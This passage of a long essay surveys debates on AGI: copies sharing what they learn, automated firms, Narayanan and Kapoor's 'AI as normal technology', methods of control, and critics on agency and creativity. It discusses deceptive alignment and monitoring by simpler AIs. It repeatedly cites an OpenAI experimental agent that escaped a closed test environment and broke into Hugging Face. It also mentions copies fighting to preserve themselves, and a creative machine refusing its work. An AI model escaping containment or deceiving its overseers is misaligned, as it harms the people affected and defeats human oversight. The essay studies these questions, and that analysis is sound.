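Adding agents helps less when parts of a job have to happen in order. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967, to calculate the effect. If workers can share a fraction f of a job and the rest must happen step by step, n workers finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one. When f is 90%, 10,000 workers are only about ten times as fast as one, and when f is 99% they are about 99 times as fast. According to the reading-group guide, this is why a single fast mind can generally do at least as well as a comparable group of slower ones.

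Sotala also gives the standard reply that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and that the share of the work the processors can divide among themselves grows with the problem. For example, if each attempt to find a proof has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one proof. The successful attempt still has to be recognised, but a computer can check formal proofs automatically. No such check exists for business strategies or theories of history, so a thousand plausible answers could leave people no wiser.

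Human science gives some reason to doubt that more minds produce proportionally more knowledge. Patel argues that how fast societies come up with ideas has depended mainly on population size, so millions of AGIs would be extraordinarily inventive. But a commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter concluded that adding scientists now accomplishes almost nothing. That conclusion is too strong, because lists of great discoveries can include only so many names. Another commenter, a physicist who had worked on graphene, replied that each experiment was much harder than the one before. Still, diminishing returns would also affect a population of copies, which might exhaust the easier problems in a few weeks.

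### Shared learning and memory

According to notes by Stellar Moments, Hinton said in a lecture that copies of a neural network can share what each one learns in a way that people can't. He compared them to a thousand students who each take a different one of a university's thousand courses and, a few years later, all know the content of every course.

Copies of a digital mind start with identical weights. Each processes different data and works out how it would change every weight to learn from that data. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result, so each learns something from data it never saw. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. The lecture notes put a sentence at about 100 bits. On these figures, one exchange carries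 as many bits as ten billion sentences.

Counting bits exaggerates the advantage, however. A trillion tiny adjustments may amount to only a few lessons, and an expert can learn a great deal from one sentence because they already know most of what it refers to. Hinton's estimate of how much more efficiently digital minds share information varies from millions of times, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* of 2025, to billions of times, in the notes. The advantage is still real, and current systems have it during training. Hinton gives it as one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

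Copies of a model mostly lose the ability to share what they learn once they start work. Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed after training, so a copy that spends all day learning how a hospital runs its pharmacy will be no better at it the next day, and the other copies will learn nothing. It can leave notes, as a human pharmacist would. The 10,000 agents likewise worked together by sending messages, which made them more like a very large research group than like Hinton's students. Developers can use records of such work to train the next model, but that takes much longer than the hourly exchange Bostrom imagined, in which a billion copies would all know whatever any one of them had learned in the previous hour.

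Bostrom also noted that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in the same format. Copies that learned separately for a long time might become so different that averaging their weights would damage what each had learned. Sharing would also spread any false lesson that one copy drew from its experience.

People can hold only four or five items in mind at once. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits over the long term, far less than a cheap smartphone does. An AI agent can work with much more. The typical task that Epoch AI uses to compare chips gives the model 262,000 tokens of stored text, about the length of a couple of novels, and the model can refer to any sentence in it.

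But this requires agents to go back over the text again and again. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, came from stored text that the models had already processed. At one consultancy, 96% of its agents' input in September was old conversation. Reusing stored text costs much less than processing it from scratch, but it takes up fast memory chips, which are already scarce. An agent with fixed weights is like someone who has to consult a perfect diary before every decision, whereas a person who has learned to ride a bicycle no longer needs to reread the instructions.

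### Editing, retraining and rest

Engineers can change part of a program, test whether it works better, and go back to a saved copy of the original if it doesn't. A surgeon can't add neurons to part of a healthy brain to see whether the patient gets better at algebra, then take them out again if it doesn't work. Sotala imagines a digital mind that makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, gives each a different modification, tests them all for a long time and keeps the best.

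Improvements to software alone can be very large. Sotala cites a test problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. A digital mind might also add new faculties. The human brain corrects for lighting automatically, so people see a blue cup as blue in almost any light, but programmers have to work out laboriously whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Sotala discusses a proposed "codic cortex" that would let a digital mind perceive code as directly as people perceive colour. This is still hypothetical, but if it worked, it would be a route to quality superintelligence.

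The hard part of improving a digital mind is knowing what to change. According to Sotala, the core of intelligence might fit into a compact theory, like relativity, or it might be more like a Swiss army knife, a collection of special tricks that somebody would have to improve one by one. Today's neural networks look more like the second. Developers can retrain a model many times and go back to an earlier version if it gets worse, which nobody can do with a person. But they rarely know which of the model's billions of weights to alter to give it a particular skill, so they train it on more examples and test the result. Each attempt is expensive for the largest models.

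A digital mind that could alter its own motives would also risk making itself believe that it had achieved its goals when it hadn't, and it might then no longer want to repair the mistake. Researchers call this wireheading. Sotala gives the example of an upload who dreads the death of friends and removes the stress by creating a delusion that they are always alive.

Freedom from fatigue is a simpler advantage, and AI systems already have it. A person working eight hours a day would need eleven days to match the 88 hours that the agents worked without a break. Sotala describes how even an upload, which would presumably get tired like the person it came from, could avoid fatigue. Its owner could save a copy while it was rested and motivated, run the upload until it tired, then delete it and start again from the saved copy. An AGI might not need boredom at all. Agents do have a problem a little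 like fatigue, because the stored text from a task keeps growing and takes up more memory. Clearing that text also erases whatever the agent hasn't written down elsewhere.

### Coordination and the automated firm

Large groups of people often fail to get what all their members want. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that when everybody benefits from a result and no one person's effort makes much difference, each person has a reason to let others do the work. Sotala thinks copies of one digital mind could avoid this if their makers gave them a common goal and no self-interest. Such a copy might accept deletion as long as the others continued the task. Bostrom calls a group like this a "copy clan".

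Identical copies of a digital mind would not necessarily cooperate, however, and perfect cooperation remains hypothetical. Coordination depends on the copies' goals and instructions. If each copy wants to preserve itself, two copies may fight over the last computer even though they have the same motive. Present AI systems also take much of their purpose from instructions, so if a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, its copies will work against each other.

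Patel's essay combines these advantages in an imagined company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He means future AGIs that can do basically anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure that the picture is roughly right. A digital version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, runs the company. The human Pichai can't follow hundreds of products and relies on filtered reports. The AI version would send specialised copies of itself to review every piece of code and answer every customer, then absorb what they had learned. These copies would share the company's goals, so employees with their own agendas would no longer distort its decisions. Instead of spending heavily on finding talented people, as it does now, Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing power for this one executive, since a single good decision could be worth billions.

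An automated company could also copy everything that makes it good into a new industry and keep whichever versions did best. Successful human companies rarely manage to copy themselves, because so much of what makes them good lies in particular people and their habits.

Sotala also compares digital minds with large organisations, and considers the objection that AGI would only give such organisations more of the power they already have. He replies that an organisation can add people but can't make any of them think faster, and that it gets less efficient as it grows. A firm of the kind Patel describes would have neither limitation if merging and cooperation worked as he hopes. Present systems lack both. Companies can already run many copies of a model, give them different roles and let them pass on their results in writing, which is useful but much more ordinary.

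A firm of copies would also be more prone than most human organisations to shared mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error one time in ten. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent will all miss it only one time in a thousand, but three identical reviewers who check the work in the same way could all miss it one time in ten. Developers can reduce the problem by giving copies different instructions, information or training, though each difference in training makes it harder for the copies to use their weights to share what they learn. Human teams already have some variety because their members have led different lives.

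Copies of an AI can't find an error they all share by asking one another, so a firm made of them would need an outside test, the way a mathematician uses a proof checker or a biologist runs an experiment. Patel thinks that test would still be profit and loss, and that a firm large enough to escape it might drift away from what customers want. He also concedes that the old problem of employees with their own agendas could come back in a worse form, between AI executives who know everything about the company and shareholders who know as little as they do now.

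## The view that AI is a normal technology under human control

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks people should refuse to let anything like Patel's automated firm exist. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, he said that a world where AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be a dystopia, even if the AI were perfectly aligned with human wishes. He also thinks people can avoid it, because they decide where to use AI. He and Sayash Kapoor gave their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

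"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is a tool, and that people can and should keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Its claim that AI is normal technology is a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. The term includes transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and the paper expects AI to transform the economy too, over decades. It leaves out military AI and presents its forecast as a median outcome, not a certainty.

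Many readers stumble over the word "normal". Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal, however long it takes to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, admitted that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they wanted to oppose the idea that AI is an exception to everything people know about technology. The word suits their claims about speed and about who is in charge. It is misleading about size, because they allow that machines might one day do every task that people do today. (They think people would by then have moved on to other tasks.)

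### Why better AI doesn't quickly change the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several steps that news about AI often treats as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into applications, such as a program that writes and tests code. People and firms adopt the applications, and eventually rearrange their work, organisations and sometimes laws around them. Methods can improve very fast, but each later step has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so a sudden leap in methods wouldn't cause a sudden leap in economic output.

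"AI as Normal Technology" grants that methods have become much more general, and describes this progress as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task. Before machine learning, programmers had to devise the logic for every task. Afterwards, it was enough to collect examples. Large language models then made it almost trivial to build a translation program. The top rung might seem to be an AGI that can do everything without anybody building an application.

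Narayanan and Kapoor think the ladder works this way only when a computer can simulate the task or when mistakes do little harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. But this took more than two decades because engineers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. A general method may also be only a small part of a product. Social media companies use machine learning to choose what people see, but still need roughly a million lines of other code.

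An application can fail even if its method looks good. The software company Epic built a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This made sepsis easier to identify in old records, but it couldn't help warn a doctor who hadn't yet noticed anything.

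Other limits come from outside the computer. Much of what workers know isn't written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Companies may not want to share sensitive records with an AI developer. Some knowledge requires experiments on people. Narayanan noted in the Seoul keynote that trials of a medical treatment often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

The most detailed reply to the essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken two decades because AI learns inefficiently from data. It sees no reason why future AI shouldn't learn more efficiently than people. This is a good answer for driving, although the teenager has also spent about sixteen years learning how objects and people move. The argument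 is weaker for medicine, where even a fast learner has to wait for results, such as for cells to grow.

### Forty years of electric factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example comes from the economist Paul David's work on electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had almost no visible effect on productivity statistics. A factory at the time had one large steam engine, which drove the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced steam with electricity but left everything else as it was, and they gained little.

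The large gains came when factory owners realised that electric power could go wherever a machine needed it. They could then arrange the whole factory around a production line, but they also had to train, hire and manage workers differently, and learning how took many experiments in many industries. Narayanan thinks companies that expect an AI agent to be a "drop-in replacement" for a human worker are repeating the owners' first mistake.

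But AI, unlike electricity, might be able to redesign a factory. If the slow part was working out a better way to organise production, a machine that is good at thinking could speed that up, and past technologies would be a poor guide. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that language models are so general, and in some ways so humanlike, that people can fit them into their work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. The group adds that a superintelligence could help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

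The best answer to this is that much of the delay has causes other than a lack of ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising it. Recognising that the system is out of date doesn't require superintelligence, but replacing it requires agreement among the people and institutions involved, some of whom may have good reasons to go slowly.

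New companies could avoid part of this problem. Mounk suggested to Narayanan that a company designed around AI from the start might use it to replace much more human judgement than existing firms can. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a bigger transformation. Such a company would have no old habits to change, though it would still need licences, customers and someone to take responsibility when things go wrong. The history of electrification is therefore better evidence about hospitals and airports than about businesses that a newcomer can enter with a website.

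### How much people actually use AI

According to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces things like text, images or code) in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people produced about a quarter more during the hours they used AI.

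Newer surveys still show a wide gap between trying AI and relying on it. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

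These figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. For every employee who uses AI daily, more than two use it less often, and most companies report no effect on profit. But profit is an imperfect measure. If AI makes every firm in an industry more efficient, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits flat even though the work has changed a great deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain in the guide that people confuse deployment with diffusion. OpenAI can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day. But nearly a year after it released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

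The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that people bring AI to work without waiting for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The gap between 76% and 12% is probably due largely to what each survey counted as use. Neither figure shows how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment, which would be more useful to know.

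People may also have good reasons for using AI less than they could. Narayanan's team at Princeton tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy reliably succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those and keep the rest. But if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time at any task, somebody has to check everything it does.

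### Adoption inside the laboratories

Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't slow down AI companies. The AI Futures Project cares mainly about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories face little regulation, know how to use AI better than anybody else and start using their latest models right away. If AI sped up their research enough, its abilities could increase enormously before ordinary businesses had trained their staff to use it. In 2025 the group expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

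Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this loop wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI, such as drug trials, lie outside the system, and a better technical design can't remove them.

The argument that AI's effects depend on adoption works better for benefits than for harms. A new drug does nothing until doctors prescribe it, but an AI system can harm people who never adopted it. For example, OpenAI's experimental agent broke into Hugging Face without needing Hugging Face to adopt it first.

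*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a critic who divides the question in much the same way. He agrees that the economy so far looks the way it should if AI is a normal technology. But he thinks the risks from hacking and biology aren't normal and justify extraordinary measures, such as restricting what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, meaning better able to limit and recover from harm whatever causes it. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for this.

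### From intelligence to power

Narayanan and Kapoor think Good's argument and the second species argument are mistaken to start from intelligence. They doubt that anyone can rank species on a single scale of intelligence, and they argue that power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and technology let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology.

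If human ability comes largely from tools, a better AI doesn't have to leave people behind, because they can use it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI alone with people using AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent. They make an exception for tasks such as chess, where speed matters so much that a player can hardly do better than defer to the computer. They expect few important tasks to be like this, and predict that forecasting and persuasion won't be.

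The AI Futures Project makes fun of the objection that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale by citing *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. The paper applies the same reasoning to size and concludes that no machine could be larger than a human. Size also has several dimensions, and it isn't obvious whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but it doesn't settle who would hold power, since a jumbo jet is much larger than its pilot and still goes where the pilot steers it.

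A more serious problem is that an AI can also use tools. If people owe their power to knowledge and technology more than to their brains, an AI that can read the same books and operate the same machines might acquire that power too. The comparison with our ancestors shows that biology doesn't determine how powerful humans can become, but it gives no reason to think that only humans can become so.

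Counting a person and an AI as a team also makes it nearly impossible for the AI alone to win, because the team can always match it by doing whatever it recommends. In that case, the person contributes nothing except agreement. The comparison is therefore reassuring only if people actually direct the AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor have to explain how people would do so.

### Keeping capability from becoming power

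Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of superintelligence as a chain with two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and people then lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so people have to break the chain at one of these steps. In their account, those who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping power away from very capable systems and put their hopes in alignment, which means making an AI that won't act against people even if it is very powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from getting that much power.

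Most of the methods proposed for keeping AI under human control are old. Computer security has the principle of least privilege, which gives a program access only to what its task requires. Engineers build fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses some limit. Companies can audit an AI before they use it, monitor it afterwards and make its actions reversible. A simpler and more reliable AI can monitor a more capable one.

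Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action an AI takes, which would leave that person like the engineer with ten thousand designs to read each week. Auditing and monitoring are supposed to let the engineer keep control without reading every design.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to catch bad systems early. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. A cleverer system might behave well until it had power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this only an engineering problem, though an important one, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

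Later events have tested this part of the essay more than any other. The robot example depends on faults showing up early and on correction removing them, whereas Carlsmith worries that correction may only hide them. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, the sort of barrier that Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on. Its escape makes it harder to believe that control requires no technical breakthroughs, though one failure doesn't show that such barriers can't work, and a second barrier might have stopped the agent.

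Companies also have to want control enough to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will mostly ensure this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they think regulation should do the rest. Their example is self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. They admit that this worked less well for social media, partly because its harms are much harder to trace to a product than those of a car crash.

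### Directing and checking as work

Keeping AI under human control takes work, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that this will be a growing share of the work people do. Factories went through a similar change, and people who once did the manual work now monitor assembly lines, program robots and check quality. Narayanan and Kapoor also quote Karen Levy's study of truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, keep food at the right temperature, secure loads and deal with customers. A self-driving truck would take over highway driving long before it could do all these other tasks.

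Narayanan told Mounk that most thinking jobs have three layers, each taking about a third of the time. In software these are deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for mistakes. AI has mainly shortened the coding. Even if it eliminated coding time entirely, the job would still take two thirds as long, so each engineer could do at most 50% more work. Narayanan adds that the other two layers have grown to fill the time saved. He said AI already writes most code, yet the number of software engineers is still increasing. In Seoul he compared these engineers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

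Mounk asked whether this only reflects how far the technology has come. The calculation would fail if agents learned to choose worthwhile problems and test their own solutions, and three and a half years of very fast progress give reason to think they might. Narayanan's reply depends heavily on accountability, the rule that somebody must answer for what a company delivers. But people made that rule and could change it. If an AI became better than people at every layer, the human job would survive only because laws, customers or employers required it.

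So far, labour market data fit Narayanan's view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted in May that US growth was average and unemployment was under 5%, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, although Hinton had predicted about a decade earlier that they would be practically extinct within five years. On the other side, Thompson cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%. Today's employment figures are little evidence for or against that forecast, since people who expect recursive self-improvement don't claim that AI has already transformed the job market.

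### What the authors have changed

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis as a claim about cause and effect. They argued that a long chain of events lies between an increase in AI's abilities and its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They never claimed that AI would stop improving, and they wrote that neither the disappointing release of GPT-5 nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis.

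They did change their minds about why AI seems to be arriving so fast. They had attributed the feeling to a cognitive bias, but now think there is a real reason for it. In the 1990s, expensive computers and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet. New AI abilities reach everybody at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

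When the AI 2027 team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it would be pretty much like 2025. With a few weeks to go, their prediction looks right for most workplaces but badly wrong for mathematics.

The bigger change concerns recursive self-improvement. In the original essay they discussed it only briefly, because they thought the speed of progress in methods wasn't directly relevant to AI's impact. In the 2025 guide they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, but conceded in a footnote that self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 Narayanan had moved the exception into his opening argument, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

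He still doubted that self-improvement would suddenly put everybody out of work. He said the term could mean either software that automatically tries small changes and keeps the ones that help, or replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He also distinguished self-improvement from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of the four guarantees any of the others. He agreed with people who say AGI is already here, but only in the sense that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better.

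In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first item on its agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They also wrote that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", a very different tone from the original essay, which said that control needs no drastic policies. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. If agents start to pass, Narayanan and Kapoor may have to give up more than a detail of their view, since they wrote in 2025 that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong wholesale.

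## The view that present AI is neither an agent nor a creator

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for human control rests mostly on how people adopt technology. Other critics argue from the nature of today's systems. Some say that an AI has no intentions, so it can't be an agent. Others say that it only rearranges what people have already written. The physicist David Deutsch says that real creativity would make a machine a person, and that no present machine is one. All three objections can lead to the conclusion that AI is "just a tool", but they have different premises. Deutsch's view also implies that a machine that could really create would be entitled to refuse the work it was given.

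### Intention and forethought

In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) rejects Harari's claim that AI is an agent. Margaryan defines agency as acting with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, much the same list the psychologist Albert Bandura used to describe human agency. Roughly, this means that a person forms a plan, anticipates what will happen, keeps to the plan or corrects it, and can step back to ask whether the aim was worth having. Margaryan states, without arguing the point at length, that machines currently can't do these things, and concludes that people should treat AI as an advanced tool.

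Margaryan also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, because collaborators need comparable powers of intentional action and moral responsibility. The essay quotes the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 expected people to set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results while computers did the routine work. Machines have since taken over some of the work he expected people to do. In the 2000s, King's robot scientist Adam formulated hypotheses about yeast, although its makers set the goal.

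Margaryan draws on the classicist Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas, who want developers to build AI as "intelligent tools" that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), they argue that Aristotle's ethics offers the best framework for dealing with AI. The lecture abstract in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Josiah Ober* describes Aristotle's notorious doctrine that some people are slaves "by nature", intelligent but unable to reason about their own good, so others should direct them as "animate tools". The doctrine is false of people, but it distinguishes the ability to solve a problem from the ability to judge whether solving it would be good. A machine might have much of the first ability and none of the second. On this view, intelligence alone, however great, would not show that a machine was more than a tool.

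Whether an AI's performance could count against Margaryan's view depends on what the four features are. If they are abilities, they come in degrees, and some agents have a good deal of them. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face found its own way past the barriers, which takes some sort of planning and self-correction. Self-reflexivity is harder to find, since OpenAI supplied the task and the agent apparently never questioned it. If the features require conscious experience, such as feeling that an intention is one's own, no behaviour could settle whether an AI has them. Margaryan's claim would then be about what a system is, and it might well be true.

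Margaryan's warning about responsibility is more convincing. Citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, Margaryan argues that people who attribute agency to machines are actually transferring it to whoever designs and controls them. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, saying "the AI decided" may hide the role of the manager who chose its rules. This is a good reason to keep asking who is in charge, but it doesn't require the software to be a tool, since employers are also responsible for the work of their employees, who are agents.

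### A technology like writing or the market

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) makes a different argument, about where a model's knowledge comes from. It compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. Print and markets helped to transform whole societies, so the comparison isn't meant to belittle AI. Farrell and colleagues think AI's effects will differ markedly from those of steam or electricity.

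Farrell and colleagues' clearest example is a market price. If a drought ruins a harvest, the price of wheat rises and a baker buys less, without needing to know about the drought. The price sums up what thousands of people know and leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model does something similar with text. Training estimates which words are likely to follow which in an enormous body of human writing, and the model uses those estimates to generate new text. It can also transform what it has absorbed, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training, though the chatbot's conversational manner hides them. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Peter Rabbit, an imaginary agent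 that makes information easier to take in.

In Farrell and colleagues' account, real agents perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and invent new goals, while cultural technologies pass on the results. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do what agents do, since brains do it. But they deny that "scaling", meaning more data and computing power for the same designs, will enable large models to do it. They cite hallucinations as evidence, arguing that models produce these false statements because they have no conception of truth and falsity.

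Shalizi (2025), one of the four, more bluntly called the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

This is a better description of a model trained only on text than of what developers have added since. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model tries many solutions, a program tests them, and training strengthens whatever worked. The model may learn things this way that nobody had written down. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, is the extreme case. An agent also gets new information when it runs a program and reads the error message. A proof checker can reject the model's false statements whether or not the model has any conception of truth. So even if Farrell and colleagues are right that scaling alone won't turn a large model into an agent, a large model could still be the main component of one.

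Their paper does make the testable prediction that large models, because they reproduce what is usual in their training data, will be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. The mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are evidence against this, at least where a computer can check the answer. But the paper also says that models might reveal patterns no individual person could see, and that people could use them as maps of uncharted territory. A discovery made with AI therefore wouldn't refute the account as a whole, under which the discovery could be credited to everybody whose writing went into the model.

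In *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If so, better performance won't turn a model into an agent, just as more books won't turn a library into a librarian. They also write that, with the right access to a model and its training texts, one can trace an output back to individual sources and their authors. If the decisive step in an AI's new proof were traced to a lemma in a forgotten paper, the AI would have been a superb library. If the step were traced only to textbooks that every specialist had read, the AI would have found something in them that the specialists had missed. A human mathematician's ideas could presumably be traced to textbooks as well.

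### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Reorganising what people have already made covers a great deal, including much of what people ordinarily call creative. The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in her book *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished three kinds of creativity by how a new idea relates to older ones:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
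- **Exploratory creativity** finds something new within an accepted set of rules, which Boden called a conceptual space. A composer who writes a new fugue does this, and so does a chess player who discovers a new opening.
- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms join up in open chains until August Kekulé proposed that those in benzene form a ring.

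Boden's kinds of creativity don't rank ideas by importance. A combination can change a whole field, and a transformation can be a bad idea that everyone rightly ignores. Other scales do rank importance. *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) describes one that runs from "mini-c", a pupil's private insight, to "Big-C", work like Darwin's that changes a whole field.

Margaryan's argument is compatible with machines having all three of Boden's kinds of creativity, since a system without intentions might still come up with a ring where everybody expected a chain. Farrell and colleagues readily allow combination, and exploration too if models can serve as maps of uncharted territory. But they think only an agent can build a new picture of the world or invent a new goal, so they deny large models this ability, which is closest to transformation.

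Whether a machine has transformed a space is hard to test because the answer depends on how the space is defined. If the space contains every statement provable from the standard axioms, even the most original proof only explores it. If the space is the set of methods that specialists were already using, any proof with a new method transforms it. A critic can always choose the bigger space and conclude that the machine merely explored. By that standard, Kekulé was merely exploring the possible arrangements of atoms. So the claim that AI can't transform anything is worth testing only if the critic says in advance which rules the machine would have to change.

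### Why Deutsch thinks a machine creator would be a person

Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, sets a higher standard for creativity than Boden's first two kinds require. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people do this by guessing an explanation, criticising the guess and guessing again. Even an apprentice who copies someone making a fire has to guess what the groove in the wood is for.

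Deutsch contrasts this with chess programs, which he says have improved since Turing's first design in 1948 only by confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could choose the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or get bored and invent another game. In Boden's terms, a chess engine explores very well, but Deutsch wouldn't call it creative, because its objective never changes. Thinkers in his sense invent and revise their objectives as they go, so something like Boden's transformation is part of all creative thought.

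Novelty alone doesn't impress David Deutsch. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker, the psychologist Steven Pinker called ChatGPT "pretty creative" and cited a poem about electrons on Deutsch's website. Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has ever seen.

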